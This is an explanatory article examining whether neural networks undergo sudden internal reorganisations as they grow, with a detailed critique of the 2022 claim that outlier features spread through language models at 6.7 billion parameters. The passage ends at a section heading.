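# Phase shifts in neural network structure with increasing size: what the evidence shows and how far scaling arguments rest on it

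## What a phase shift in a neural network would be

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that predict text, and much of their improvement has come from making them bigger and training them on more text. "Bigger" usually means having more parameters, and large models have many billions of them.

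A phase shift in a neural network would be a sudden reorganisation of its internal structure once its parameter count passes a certain value. Some researchers report such changes, although most people who build neural networks expect growth to change them gradually. The best-known case is a 2022 observation that unusually large values spread to every layer of language models at about 6.7 billion parameters.

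The claim examined here is that neural networks undergo sudden internal reorganisations of this kind as they get larger, and that only a few more remain before general intelligence, meaning the ability to do most of the cognitive work that people can do. One can accept the first part and reject the second, because knowing that some reorganisations have happened is not enough to tell how many remain.

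### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a list of *d* numbers, where *d* might be 4,096. This list is the token's hidden state, and the transformer revises it in a series of layers. The list keeps the same length throughout, so a fixed position in it, such as the 1,500th number, can be followed across tokens and layers. Each such position is called a feature dimension.

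Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds something to the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms within networks, write the steps roughly as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation called normalisation:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next layer) = *h′* + FeedForward(*h′*)

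Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so a token's hidden state at any depth is its starting state plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. If one block adds a very large number to a feature dimension, that number can persist through many later layers unless another block cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. The block computes three shorter lists from each hidden state, called the query, the key and the value. To find how much token A should draw on token B, it multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length. The result is B's score, and the block computes one for every token A might draw on. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become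 weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Token A then receives the weighted average of those tokens' values. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own parameters.

An attention head's softmax weights always sum to one, so the head has to put that weight on some tokens even when none of them is useful to it.

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies that token's hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each one (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to *d* numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

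Nearly all the parameters are in these matrices, so a model's size is easy to estimate. In a common layout, each layer has four *d* by *d* attention matrices and two *d* by 4*d* feed-forward matrices, which together contain 12*d*² weights. When *d* is 4,096, that is about 201 million weights per layer, or about 6.4 billion in 32 layers. A network with half that *d* and 128 layers has the same total. Since networks with equal parameter counts can have very different shapes, there is reason for some caution about any threshold stated in parameters alone.

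### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how poor its predictions are. If the network gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and about 1.39 when *p* is one quarter. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent measures, which is correct for ranking models.

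Loss describes the raw text predictor. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss falls with size in a remarkably regular way. The simplest form of the regularity, known as a scaling law, is

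*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + *C* · *N*^(−α)

where *N* is the parameter count, *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and *C* and α are constants that researchers fit to trained models. The formula assumes that the amount of training text does not hold the larger models back.

With the invented values *L*∞ = 1.7, *C* = 200 and α = 0.3, a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 2.10, one with ten billion has 1.90 and one with a hundred billion has 1.80. Each tenfold increase halves the removable part of the loss, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, and perplexity falls from about 8.2 to 6.7 to 6.0. No particular size is special in the formula. Going from six to seven billion parameters, for example, lowers the loss by about 0.01, and going from seven to eight billion lowers it by slightly less.

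But that smooth loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose a network suddenly acquires a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. Its overall loss falls by only 0.004, which would be invisible on most plots. Barez and colleagues make the same point about real training runs, where aggregate loss can hide abrupt changes in individual abilities. So a smooth scaling law neither rules out phase shifts nor provides evidence for them.

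### The idea from physics

The vocabulary comes from physics, where the familiar example is boiling water. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. Density can serve as the order parameter, the quantity whose value distinguishes one phase from the other. OpenStax's *Water Properties* gives the density of liquid water as 0.9998 grams per millilitre at 0 °C and 0.9584 at 100 °C, a fall of about 4 per cent. Nave's *Saturated Vapor Pressure, Density for Water* gives the density of steam at 100 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure as 598 grams per cubic metre, or about 0.0006 grams per millilitre. The density therefore drops by a factor of roughly 1,600 at the boiling point, with no change in temperature.

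Physicists call a jump like this a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, starting at a definite point, as the magnetisation of iron does when the metal cools below a critical temperature. A crossover is a fast but smooth change with no such point, and it can look much like a true transition on a graph with few measurements.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact account of why phase transitions are sharp. Each possible value *m* of the order parameter is assigned a number *s*(*m*), and the probability of finding the system at *m* is proportional to exp(−Λ*s*(*m*)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. If *s* has two minima, one for each phase, and one is lower by 0.01, the odds favour the lower one by less than three to one when Λ is 100, and by about 10^43 to one when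 Λ is 10,000. As the control parameter changes which minimum is lower, a small system therefore moves gradually from one phase to the other, while a very large one switches abruptly. Strictly speaking, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, but a litre of water, with more than 10^25 molecules, is close enough.

A steep curve alone doesn't establish a phase transition in a neural network. Under the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the term applies only if there is an identifiable order parameter, a statistic that is small in one regime and large in the other, and if its change gets sharper as the network's width, the data or the computing power grows. Preferably, the order parameter also differs from the result being explained. If only test accuracy jumps, the jump may be an artifact of the test.

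This standard is awkward to apply to neural network size, because parameter count is both the control parameter and a measure of the system's size. In water, the control parameter (temperature) is separate from the system's size (the number of molecules). To test whether a change with parameter count sharpens in larger systems, a researcher has to specify what else should grow. Many authors don't attempt this and use "phase shift" loosely. Barez and colleagues, for example, apply the term to qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that they are discontinuous.

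The strict sense can apply to a real network, at least a tiny one. Lavie and colleagues studied a single attention head trained to copy the preceding token, using the number of training sequences as the control parameter. With softmax attention, the strength of the copying pattern jumped at around 300 sequences, and the loss dropped with it. Without softmax, the head went through a second-order transition at around 100 sequences, when it began to average evenly over the whole text, and the copying pattern grew afterwards in a gradual crossover. Their theory closely matched their trained networks. The type of transition affects whether there is any warning, because fluctuations grow as a second-order transition approaches, whereas a first-order one can arrive without that signal. These results concern the amount of training data in a one-layer network, and they don't show what happens as networks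 get bigger.

### Size, training time and test scores

Writers on neural networks use "phase transition" for changes found through different kinds of comparison. Researchers study change with model size by training separate networks with different parameter counts and comparing them once trained. To study change during training, they compare copies of a single network saved at different points. Many claims of sudden change are based on test scores, which don't measure a network's internal structure. An ability is called emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, whatever its internal cause.

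*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses the phrase in all these ways in a single passage. It cites a change during training and emergent abilities, then adds its own result about size. Between models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the internal representations of legal reasoning lost 45 per cent of their dimensions, while those of mathematical reasoning showed no such transition. But a comparison of only two sizes, almost nine times apart, cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline.

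The best-documented abrupt change in language models happens during training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form within a short window of training. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, it raises the probability of "B". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and that every model with more than one layer went through the change after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, models gained less than 0.15 nats from earlier text (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). Afterwards they gained about 0.4 nats, with little difference between models of different sizes. The abrupt change therefore happens in small and large networks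 alike. The models' structure matters only at the very bottom of the range, where a one-layer network lacks the second layer that the mechanism needs.

A change during training can still look like a change with size. Larger networks usually need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. If every model in a study is trained on the same amount of text, and some internal change occurs whenever the loss falls to a certain level, only the larger models will have changed by the end. A plot against parameter count will then show a threshold, but more training would have moved it. This concern has empirical support. Kendiukhov cites research in which pretraining loss predicts a model's abilities better than its parameter count does.

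A sudden rise in a benchmark score is rather weak evidence of a sudden reorganisation inside the network, and a reorganisation need not show up in any benchmark. In grokking, for example, a small network learning a kind of clock arithmetic first memorises its training examples and answers new ones no better than chance. Much later, its score on new examples rises sharply. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who took such networks apart found that the mechanism for the general rule had been growing gradually throughout the flat period, and that the score jumped only once this mechanism was complete and had replaced the memorised answers.

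### What abrupt changes would mean for forecasting and safety

Analysing the internals of a large network is slow and expensive, and some of the methods have so far worked only on toy models. Much of what researchers know about the mechanisms inside language models therefore comes from small ones. That knowledge is a fair guide to larger networks if they are organised in the same way. But if networks reorganise internally at some size, a mechanism mapped in a one-billion-parameter model may work differently in a model a hundred times larger, or be missing from it, and a monitoring tool that relies on the mechanism could fail without anyone noticing.

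Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed that developers can predict a model's overall loss before training it. Barez and colleagues argue that abrupt transitions prevent this kind of extrapolation for individual abilities, including dangerous ones, and that tests of a smaller or half-trained model then give limited assurance about the final one. Monitoring a model's internals might provide earlier warning, but in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers identified the warning sign after they already knew what had happened.

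The issue also matters for a current proposal. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss alone makes most sense if the things worth worrying about change roughly in step with loss. In the invented example above, a reorganisation between six and seven billion parameters would coincide with a fall in loss of about 0.01, so a company watching only loss would have no reason to stop there.

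Abruptness would also be a problem for the optimists and pessimists who count jumps. If reorganisations happen without warning and leave little trace in the loss, nobody can infer from the loss curve how many are left.

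## How a sudden change with size is measured and tested

A smooth loss curve can hide a reorganisation, so researchers have to measure the networks' internals to find one. They choose an order parameter, a number they can compute from a network's hidden states, attention weights or parameters. They compute it for a series of networks of different sizes, plot the results against size and look for a break in the curve.

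Each choice affects the answer, starting with the order parameter. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 copies of a small network on the clock arithmetic used to study grokking, and tracked the sum of each network's squared weights. In physics, fluctuations in the order parameter tend to peak at a transition. The variation in this sum between copies peaked at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), but accuracy on new examples rose fastest at epoch 145. Chen and colleagues placed the transition at epoch 145 because grokking concerns generalisation. They acknowledge that physics quantities have no established counterparts in a training run, so researchers have to argue for each match.

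### How a cut-off turns growth into a jump

A common order parameter is the share of a network's layers in which some magnitude exceeds a cut-off. An invented example shows a problem with this measure. Suppose the cut-off is 6 and the magnitudes in a network of 2.7 billion parameters are spread evenly across its layers from 4.0 to 5.9. Suppose also that they all grow as the cube root of network size.

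| Parameters (billions) | Range of layer magnitudes | Average | Share of layers above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 4.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 4.6 to 6.7 | 5.6 | 34% |
| 5 | 4.9 to 7.2 | 6.1 | 53% |
| 6.7 | 5.4 to 8.0 | 6.7 | 77% |
| 8 | 5.7 to 8.5 | 7.1 | 91% |
| 13 | 6.8 to 10.0 | 8.4 | 100% |

A researcher who had only the networks with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters would see the share of layers above the cut-off rise from zero to about 77 per cent and then to 100 per cent. But the magnitudes rose by only about 35 per cent in the first step and 25 per cent in the second, with no abrupt change at any size. The share jumps because the layers start in a narrow band just below the cut-off and cross it one after another, the first at about 2.8 billion parameters and the last at about 9.1 billion.

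Changing the cut-off moves the apparent transition. With a cut-off of 8, the share is still zero at 6.7 billion parameters and reaches 61 per cent at 13 billion, so the same networks would seem to reorganise at roughly twice the size. The 2022 observation at 6.7 billion parameters also relied on a magnitude cut-off, which was 6, but real magnitudes may not grow as smoothly as the invented ones in this example.

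The remedy is to look at the magnitudes themselves, or at another quantity with no cut-off. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which several measures can be compared. For each document, at each layer, the researchers measured how far its hidden states stand apart from those of other documents and how many directions its tokens' hidden states vary in. When these two numbers are plotted against each other, the later layers of trained models settle into one region. The researchers then examined 19 copies of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, saved during its training. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of late-layer states inside the region went from almost zero to the vast majority.

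A share inside a boundary has the same weakness as a share above a cut-off. A second quantity, how far movement in one layer carries over into the next, does not depend on a boundary, and it fell abruptly to about zero in the same interval. A third, the rate at which neighbouring paths through the layers converge, turned positive without a jump, but Song and colleagues had to pool several saved copies to estimate it, which would have blurred any jump. The carry-over measure is therefore the best evidence of an abrupt change. However, it locates the change only to within a doubling of training time, and the change came with training rather than size.

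### Sparse grids, mixed families and single runs

When a study tests only a few widely spaced model sizes, the shape of the curve between them is unmeasured. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, report a critical size of about 7 billion parameters from six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They had each model write text at different temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen) and computed an "energy" from products between the token vectors. Above a temperature of about 1.2, all the models wrote nonsense. As the temperature rose further, the energy fell again in the three smaller models but stayed high in the three larger ones.

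These results put the change between 3 and 7 billion parameters. It could be a jump at any point in that interval or a gradual shift across it. Sun and Haghighat found the same break in Qwen's mathematics and coding models, but those are further-trained versions of the same family, so they add little independent evidence. The models' design also changes in this interval. According to Qwen's published specifications, models with up to 3 billion parameters use a single matrix both to look up tokens and to score the next token, whereas the larger ones use two. Because the measure is built from token vectors, this difference might explain some or all of the break.

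Comparing models from different developers makes this problem worse. The models in *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) range from about 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and include a Qwen, a Gemma, a Llama, a derivative of SOLAR and a model called MiroThinker. Google and Meta used different training data and designs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so any difference between the two models could result from those choices as easily as from size.

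Chance can also make a gradual change look sudden. A network's training depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and often the order of its examples. Suppose the probability that a network develops some structure rises gradually with size, from 20 per cent in a small network to 50 per cent in a medium one and 80 per cent in a large one. If a researcher trains one network of each size, there is a 64 per cent chance that the structure will be absent up to some size and present in every larger network, which would look like a sharp threshold. Training ten networks of each size with different seeds would usually reveal the gradual rise. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of language models trained from different seeds, in which abilities mostly emerged at similar stages but some runs differed substantially.

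### The choice of horizontal axis

A real jump remains a jump on any continuous axis, but how steep a gradual change looks depends on the axis scale. In the invented example, the layers cross the cut-off of 6 between about 2.8 and 9.1 billion parameters. On a linear axis from zero to 100 billion, that interval takes up about 6 per cent of the width and looks abrupt. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 100 billion, where each tenfold increase has equal width, it takes up about 17 per cent. The effect is reversed for very large networks, where a change between 50 and 100 billion parameters fills half of the linear axis but only a tenth of the logarithmic one.

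A change that is visible on a linear axis may still be smooth. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and looked for transitions in its vocabulary with training steps on a linear scale. They found a distinct change as fragments gave way to words. This shows that such changes can be visible without logarithmic rescaling, but it doesn't distinguish a jump from a fast, smooth rise.

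Results can also be plotted against the computing power used in training, which takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If every network in a series reads the same amount of text, computing power is proportional to parameter count and the curve keeps its shape. If the amount of text grows in proportion to size, computing power grows as the square of parameter count, so a change that spans a factor of 3.2 in parameters spans a factor of about 10 in computing power.

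Putting loss on the axis removes the advantage larger networks get from reaching a given loss sooner. Differences in speed also affect any comparison at a fixed moment in training. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) notes that grokking times differ by orders of magnitude across system sizes, so an analysis at fixed epochs can mix networks that have already changed with others that haven't.

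### Why size is an awkward control parameter

Parameter count is more like the amount of water in a pan than the water's temperature, and adding more water at 20 °C doesn't make it boil. Increasing size alone only makes a system more likely to stay in the phase that is already most stable.

In Lavie and colleagues' formula, Λ is the system's size. If the control parameter is held fixed and the two phases' values of *s* differ by 0.01, the probability of finding the system in the preferred phase is about 52 per cent when Λ is 10, 73 per cent when Λ is 100 and over 99.9 per cent when Λ is 1,000. This change is a crossover because it doesn't happen at any particular size. Many reported transitions with parameter count should probably be called crossovers too, at least until someone shows that they get sharper when something else also grows.

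But extra parameters may change which internal arrangement training favours. If they do, parameter count acts partly like a temperature. The simplest neural network, the perceptron, shows how this can happen. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. Suppose it is given *P* examples with random yes-or-no labels. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that, as long as the inputs have no special alignment, the chance that some setting of its *N* weights fits every label equals the chance that *P* − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than *N* heads.

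The chance that a perceptron can fit 1,000 randomly labelled examples is below 0.1 per cent with 450 weights, exactly 50 per cent with 500, and above 99.9 per cent with 550. Performance can therefore change sharply with parameter count. With 2,000 examples, however, the change happens near 1,000 weights, because it depends on the number of examples per weight, which has a critical value of 2. A threshold given only in parameters would therefore apply to only one size of dataset. The same may be true of thresholds in language models, where the amount of training text, the depth and the width usually change along with the parameter count.

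### Finite-size scaling

The perceptron also illustrates the standard test for a true transition, in which the whole system grows while the ratio *P*/*N* serves as the control parameter. With 10 weights, the chance of fitting every label falls from 91 per cent at a ratio of 1.5 to 15 per cent at 2.5. With 100 weights, it falls from over 99.99 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the same range. The curves for all sizes cross at a ratio of 2, and the width of the change shrinks as 1/√*N*. Near the crossing, the curves for large networks almost coincide when the chance is plotted against (*P*/*N* − 2)√*N*.

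Physicists call this method finite-size scaling. A true transition sharpens in a regular way as the system grows, whereas a crossover stays smooth at any size.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the method to a small transformer learning clock arithmetic. They kept the network fixed and used the number of hours on the clock as the system size, choosing prime numbers from 53 to 251. They rejected width, depth and parameter count as measures of size because, they argued, changing them produces a different kind of model. The control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums used for training. The order parameter was the degree to which variation in the hidden states concentrates in its five strongest directions, which doesn't depend on test accuracy.

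With 50 seeds at each setting, the change became steeper as the task grew. A statistic describing the spread of results across seeds gave curves that crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, and the peak variation between seeds kept growing with task size. Bi and colleagues then trained networks on a finer grid of training fractions, with primes up to 397. The spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019, and the case against a smooth crossover became stronger.

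The coarse grid had suggested a continuous transition. On the finer grid, the two largest primes showed signs of a discontinuous one, but not the two separate clusters of networks that such a transition should produce. Bi and colleagues left the type of transition open. They also tested only one simple formula for a crossover, and their primes span less than a factor of ten. Even so, the addition experiments alone took about 9,800 training runs of a tiny network, which would be too expensive to repeat with a network of billions of parameters.

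Researchers have applied finite-size analysis to real language models, though the closest example varies the length of the text rather than the size of the network. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated text at different temperatures with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and measured how strongly the parts of speech at distant positions depend on one another. The total correlation grew in proportion to the length of the text below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. This is good evidence of a transition in the generated text, and larger models gave similar results, but the transition concerns temperature and is not evidence of a critical network size. *Latent Object Permanence* proposes a scaling formula with parameter count as the size variable, but only as a hypothesis,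 and its five models from assorted families could hardly test it.

Researchers can disagree about what finite-size scaling shows, even in toy systems. *Robustness of the Random Language Model* (2023) reports finite-size scaling in an artificial grammar with alphabets of 10 to 80 symbols. It also discusses a competing analysis, according to which the grammar has no true transition at any finite alphabet size.

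### What a convincing measurement would include

A real jump could still be a side effect with no bearing on what the network does, so researchers also need to interfere with the structure. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports such a test in small transformers learning arithmetic. Resetting attention heads to new random values changed how far the heads later diverged from one another, but limiting the overall size of the weights by a matching amount did not. The effect therefore depended on the pattern in the heads rather than the size of the weights. The comparison rests on ten pairs of runs, and Verma makes no claim about language models.

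Barez and colleagues describe how Catherine Olsson's team trained models with a modified attention computation that let an induction head form within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models went through their abrupt change sooner.

For a claim that networks reorganise at a certain size, full finite-size scaling is usually too expensive. A more affordable standard has five parts:

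- A dense grid of sizes, with several networks inside the interval where the change happens, so that researchers can measure its width.
- One training recipe for the whole series, with the same design and data and a stated rule for how the amount of text grows with size.
- Several random seeds at each size, enough to tell whether individual networks switch between two states or drift from one to the other.
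- An order parameter without a cut-off or, failing that, the same plot repeated for several cut-offs.
- An intervention that removes or alters the structure and affects the network's behaviour more than a matched change elsewhere.

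## The 2022 observation of outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters

The claim that language models reorganise at 6.7 billion parameters came from an attempt to save memory. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, needs about 352 gigabytes. According to Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022), running it required eight graphics processors at about $15,000 each. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would halve the memory.

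Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) set out to round a model's numbers to 8 bits without making its predictions worse. Their paper, *GPT3.int8()*, is better known as *LLM.int8()*, after the method it introduced. Existing methods worked tolerably on models with a few billion parameters but failed on larger ones. While looking for the reason, the team found outlier features, which are feature dimensions with unusually large values across many tokens and layers.

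### How one large value ruins the rounding

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. The usual method of converting a row of numbers to 8 bits scales the row so that its largest magnitude becomes 127, then rounds each entry to the nearest whole number from −127 to 127. Reversing the scaling gives back approximate values. These are spaced at the row's largest magnitude divided by 127, so a single large entry makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

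Dettmers illustrated the problem in a blog post with a row of numbers like those in a real hidden state. Part of it is enough to show the effect:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.29 | 0.34 | −2.11 | −67.0 |
| Rounded without the −67 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 0.33 | −2.11 | |
| Rounded with the −67 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.53 | −2.11 | −67.0 |

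Without the outlier, the spacing is about 0.017 and the errors are tiny. With it, the spacing is about 0.53, so two of the values round to zero, and −0.38 and −0.29 round to the same number. This loss recurs in layer after layer until little of the original information remains.

If such values turned up in only a few rows, engineers could contain the problem by giving each token's hidden state its own scale. But Dettmers and colleagues found the large values in the same few feature dimensions for most tokens, so most rows contained one. A separate scale for each feature dimension would isolate them, but it doesn't fit the way a computer multiplies a hidden state *x* by a column of weights *w*:

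*y* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*_d *w*_d

A scale shared by the whole row can be applied after the addition, but scales that differ between dimensions must be applied before it, because the sum combines the dimensions.

Dettmers and colleagues' method therefore computes the terms for the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and all the other terms in 8 bits, then adds the results. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, only 6 of the 4,096 dimensions need 16 bits. The perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model was 12.45 both before and after rounding. The benchmark scores of OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, also stayed the same, whereas ordinary 8-bit rounding had lowered the largest models' scores to chance level.

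The engineering result is therefore solid. A handful of dimensions cause most of the rounding errors in large models, but this doesn't by itself show that the models reorganise at a particular size.

### The detection rule and the ten models

The team counted a feature dimension as an outlier feature if it had values of magnitude at least 6.0 in at least 25 per cent of the layers and at least 6 per cent of the token positions. They checked the inputs to the attention block's matrices and to the feed-forward block's first matrix.

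The cut-off of 6.0 came from the rounding experiments, where perplexity stopped getting worse once the method treated every dimension with a value that large as an outlier. The team set the other two limits so that the rule would find exactly one outlier feature in the smallest model, which they described as having 125 million parameters. In the paper's appendix, the model that fits this description is OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, listed at 117 million parameters, whose one outlier feature falls exactly on both limits. Meta's 125-million-parameter model has two outlier features. The team did not use 6.7 billion parameters as a reference point in this tuning, so they did not choose the rule to make a threshold appear there.

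They applied it to four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from the open research group EleutherAI. The perplexities below are for C4, a large collection of web text. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier feature, ignoring the sign.

| Model | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median value |
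|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Meta, 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Meta, 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| Meta, 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J, 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
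| Meta, 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

### What changed between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters

In the main text, Dettmers and colleagues report that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65 to 100 per cent and the share of affected token positions rose from 35 to 75 per cent. They call this a sudden phase shift. The appendix gives slightly lower starting points of 62 and 28 per cent.

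LLM.int8() interprets the change as one of coordination between layers. In small models, outliers appear in some layers for some texts, and different layers may use different dimensions. In the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the same dimensions contain very large values from the first layer to the last. For a text of 2,048 tokens in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and about 75 per cent of positions affected, the paper calculates roughly 50,000 outlier values at each of the three places examined. That makes about 150,000 in total, all in the same 6 dimensions.

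Outliers were already known. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, studied saved copies of BERT-base, a 2018 Google model with about 110 million parameters that predicts missing words. They found the same two outlier dimensions in every copy from one training run. After about 80,000 training steps, switching off one of them made the model worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model far below the supposed threshold can therefore rely on a fixed outlier dimension. The new claim in Dettmers and colleagues' paper is about how widely such dimensions spread through the layers.

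### The same data against perplexity

People who cite the threshold often leave out the paper's second result. When the team plotted the spread of outliers against perplexity instead of parameter count, they saw a smooth rise that steepened as perplexity fell. They concluded that there is "nothing sudden about emergence". On this account, parameter count is one of several influences on when outliers spread, along with the amount and quality of the training text. Researchers might then be able to predict the change from the trend in smaller models.

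The best support for this view is the number of outlier features. As perplexity improves from 33.5 to 12.5, the count goes 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and never falls. When the models are ordered by size instead, the count falls once, from four in Meta's model with 1.3 billion parameters to two in GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. Dettmers and colleagues took this as a sign that perplexity matters more than size.

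One reversal between models from different developers is weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI and Meta trained their models on different text, and a model's perplexity on C4 depends partly on how closely its training text resembles C4. Among Meta's five models, every larger model also has a lower perplexity, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of perplexity.

The rise in affected layers is not especially smooth on the perplexity axis either. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 14.4, 13.8 and 13.3, the share of affected layers goes from 64 per cent to 52, 62 and 100. The final step of 38 percentage points comes with an improvement of only about 0.04 in loss. The smooth line in the published plot is a curve the team drew through ten points, which are consistent with either a steep but gradual rise or a jump. Still, the team preferred the gradual reading, which matters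 for anyone citing the paper as evidence of a sudden reorganisation.

### Two developers on either side of the step

The sharpest step in the data is between models from two different developers. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, according to the appendix, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is Meta's. According to its public description on Hugging Face, *GPT-J 6B*, GPT-J has 28 layers and represents the order of tokens with a scheme called rotary embedding. Its developers trained it on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI assembled. Meta's model has 32 layers, and Meta trained it on different text with different software.

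Both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The larger model has four extra layers of about 201 million weights each, which account for more than the whole difference in parameter count (the models also differ slightly in how they store their token tables). Four more layers of the same width seem unlikely to make outliers spread through an entire network. The differences in data, design and training are at least as plausible a cause.

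Dettmers and colleagues treated the variety of models as a strength, because outliers that appear in models from three developers can't be caused by a bug in one developer's software. That is a good argument that outlier features exist, but it doesn't help locate a threshold.

The nearest comparison within one family is between Meta's models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of affected layers rises from 52 to 100 per cent and the share of affected positions from 18 to 75 per cent. This is still a large change, but with no model in between, it could be gradual across that 2.5-fold range of sizes. Nor is the rise steady at smaller sizes, since the share of affected positions falls from 47 to 18 per cent between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The share of affected layers also falls, but mostly because the larger model has 32 layers and the smaller one 24. The number of affected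 layers rises slightly, from about 15 to about 17.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate size, because Meta followed the training settings that OpenAI had chosen for GPT-3. According to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, two of those settings change between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each weight adjustment, doubles from one to two million tokens. The learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, falls by a quarter. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) concluded from their own training experiments that outlier dimensions depend on how a model is trained and are not an inherent product of scale.

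Meta's series also had only one trained network at each size, so Dettmers and colleagues couldn't compute error bars, as they acknowledged. Earlier work suggests that chance could affect the number of outlier dimensions. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, trained their own copy of a small BERT model and found one outlier dimension, while the published version of the same model had two. A similar difference in a single Meta model could noticeably change the shape of the curve.

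### Whether the cut-off creates the jump

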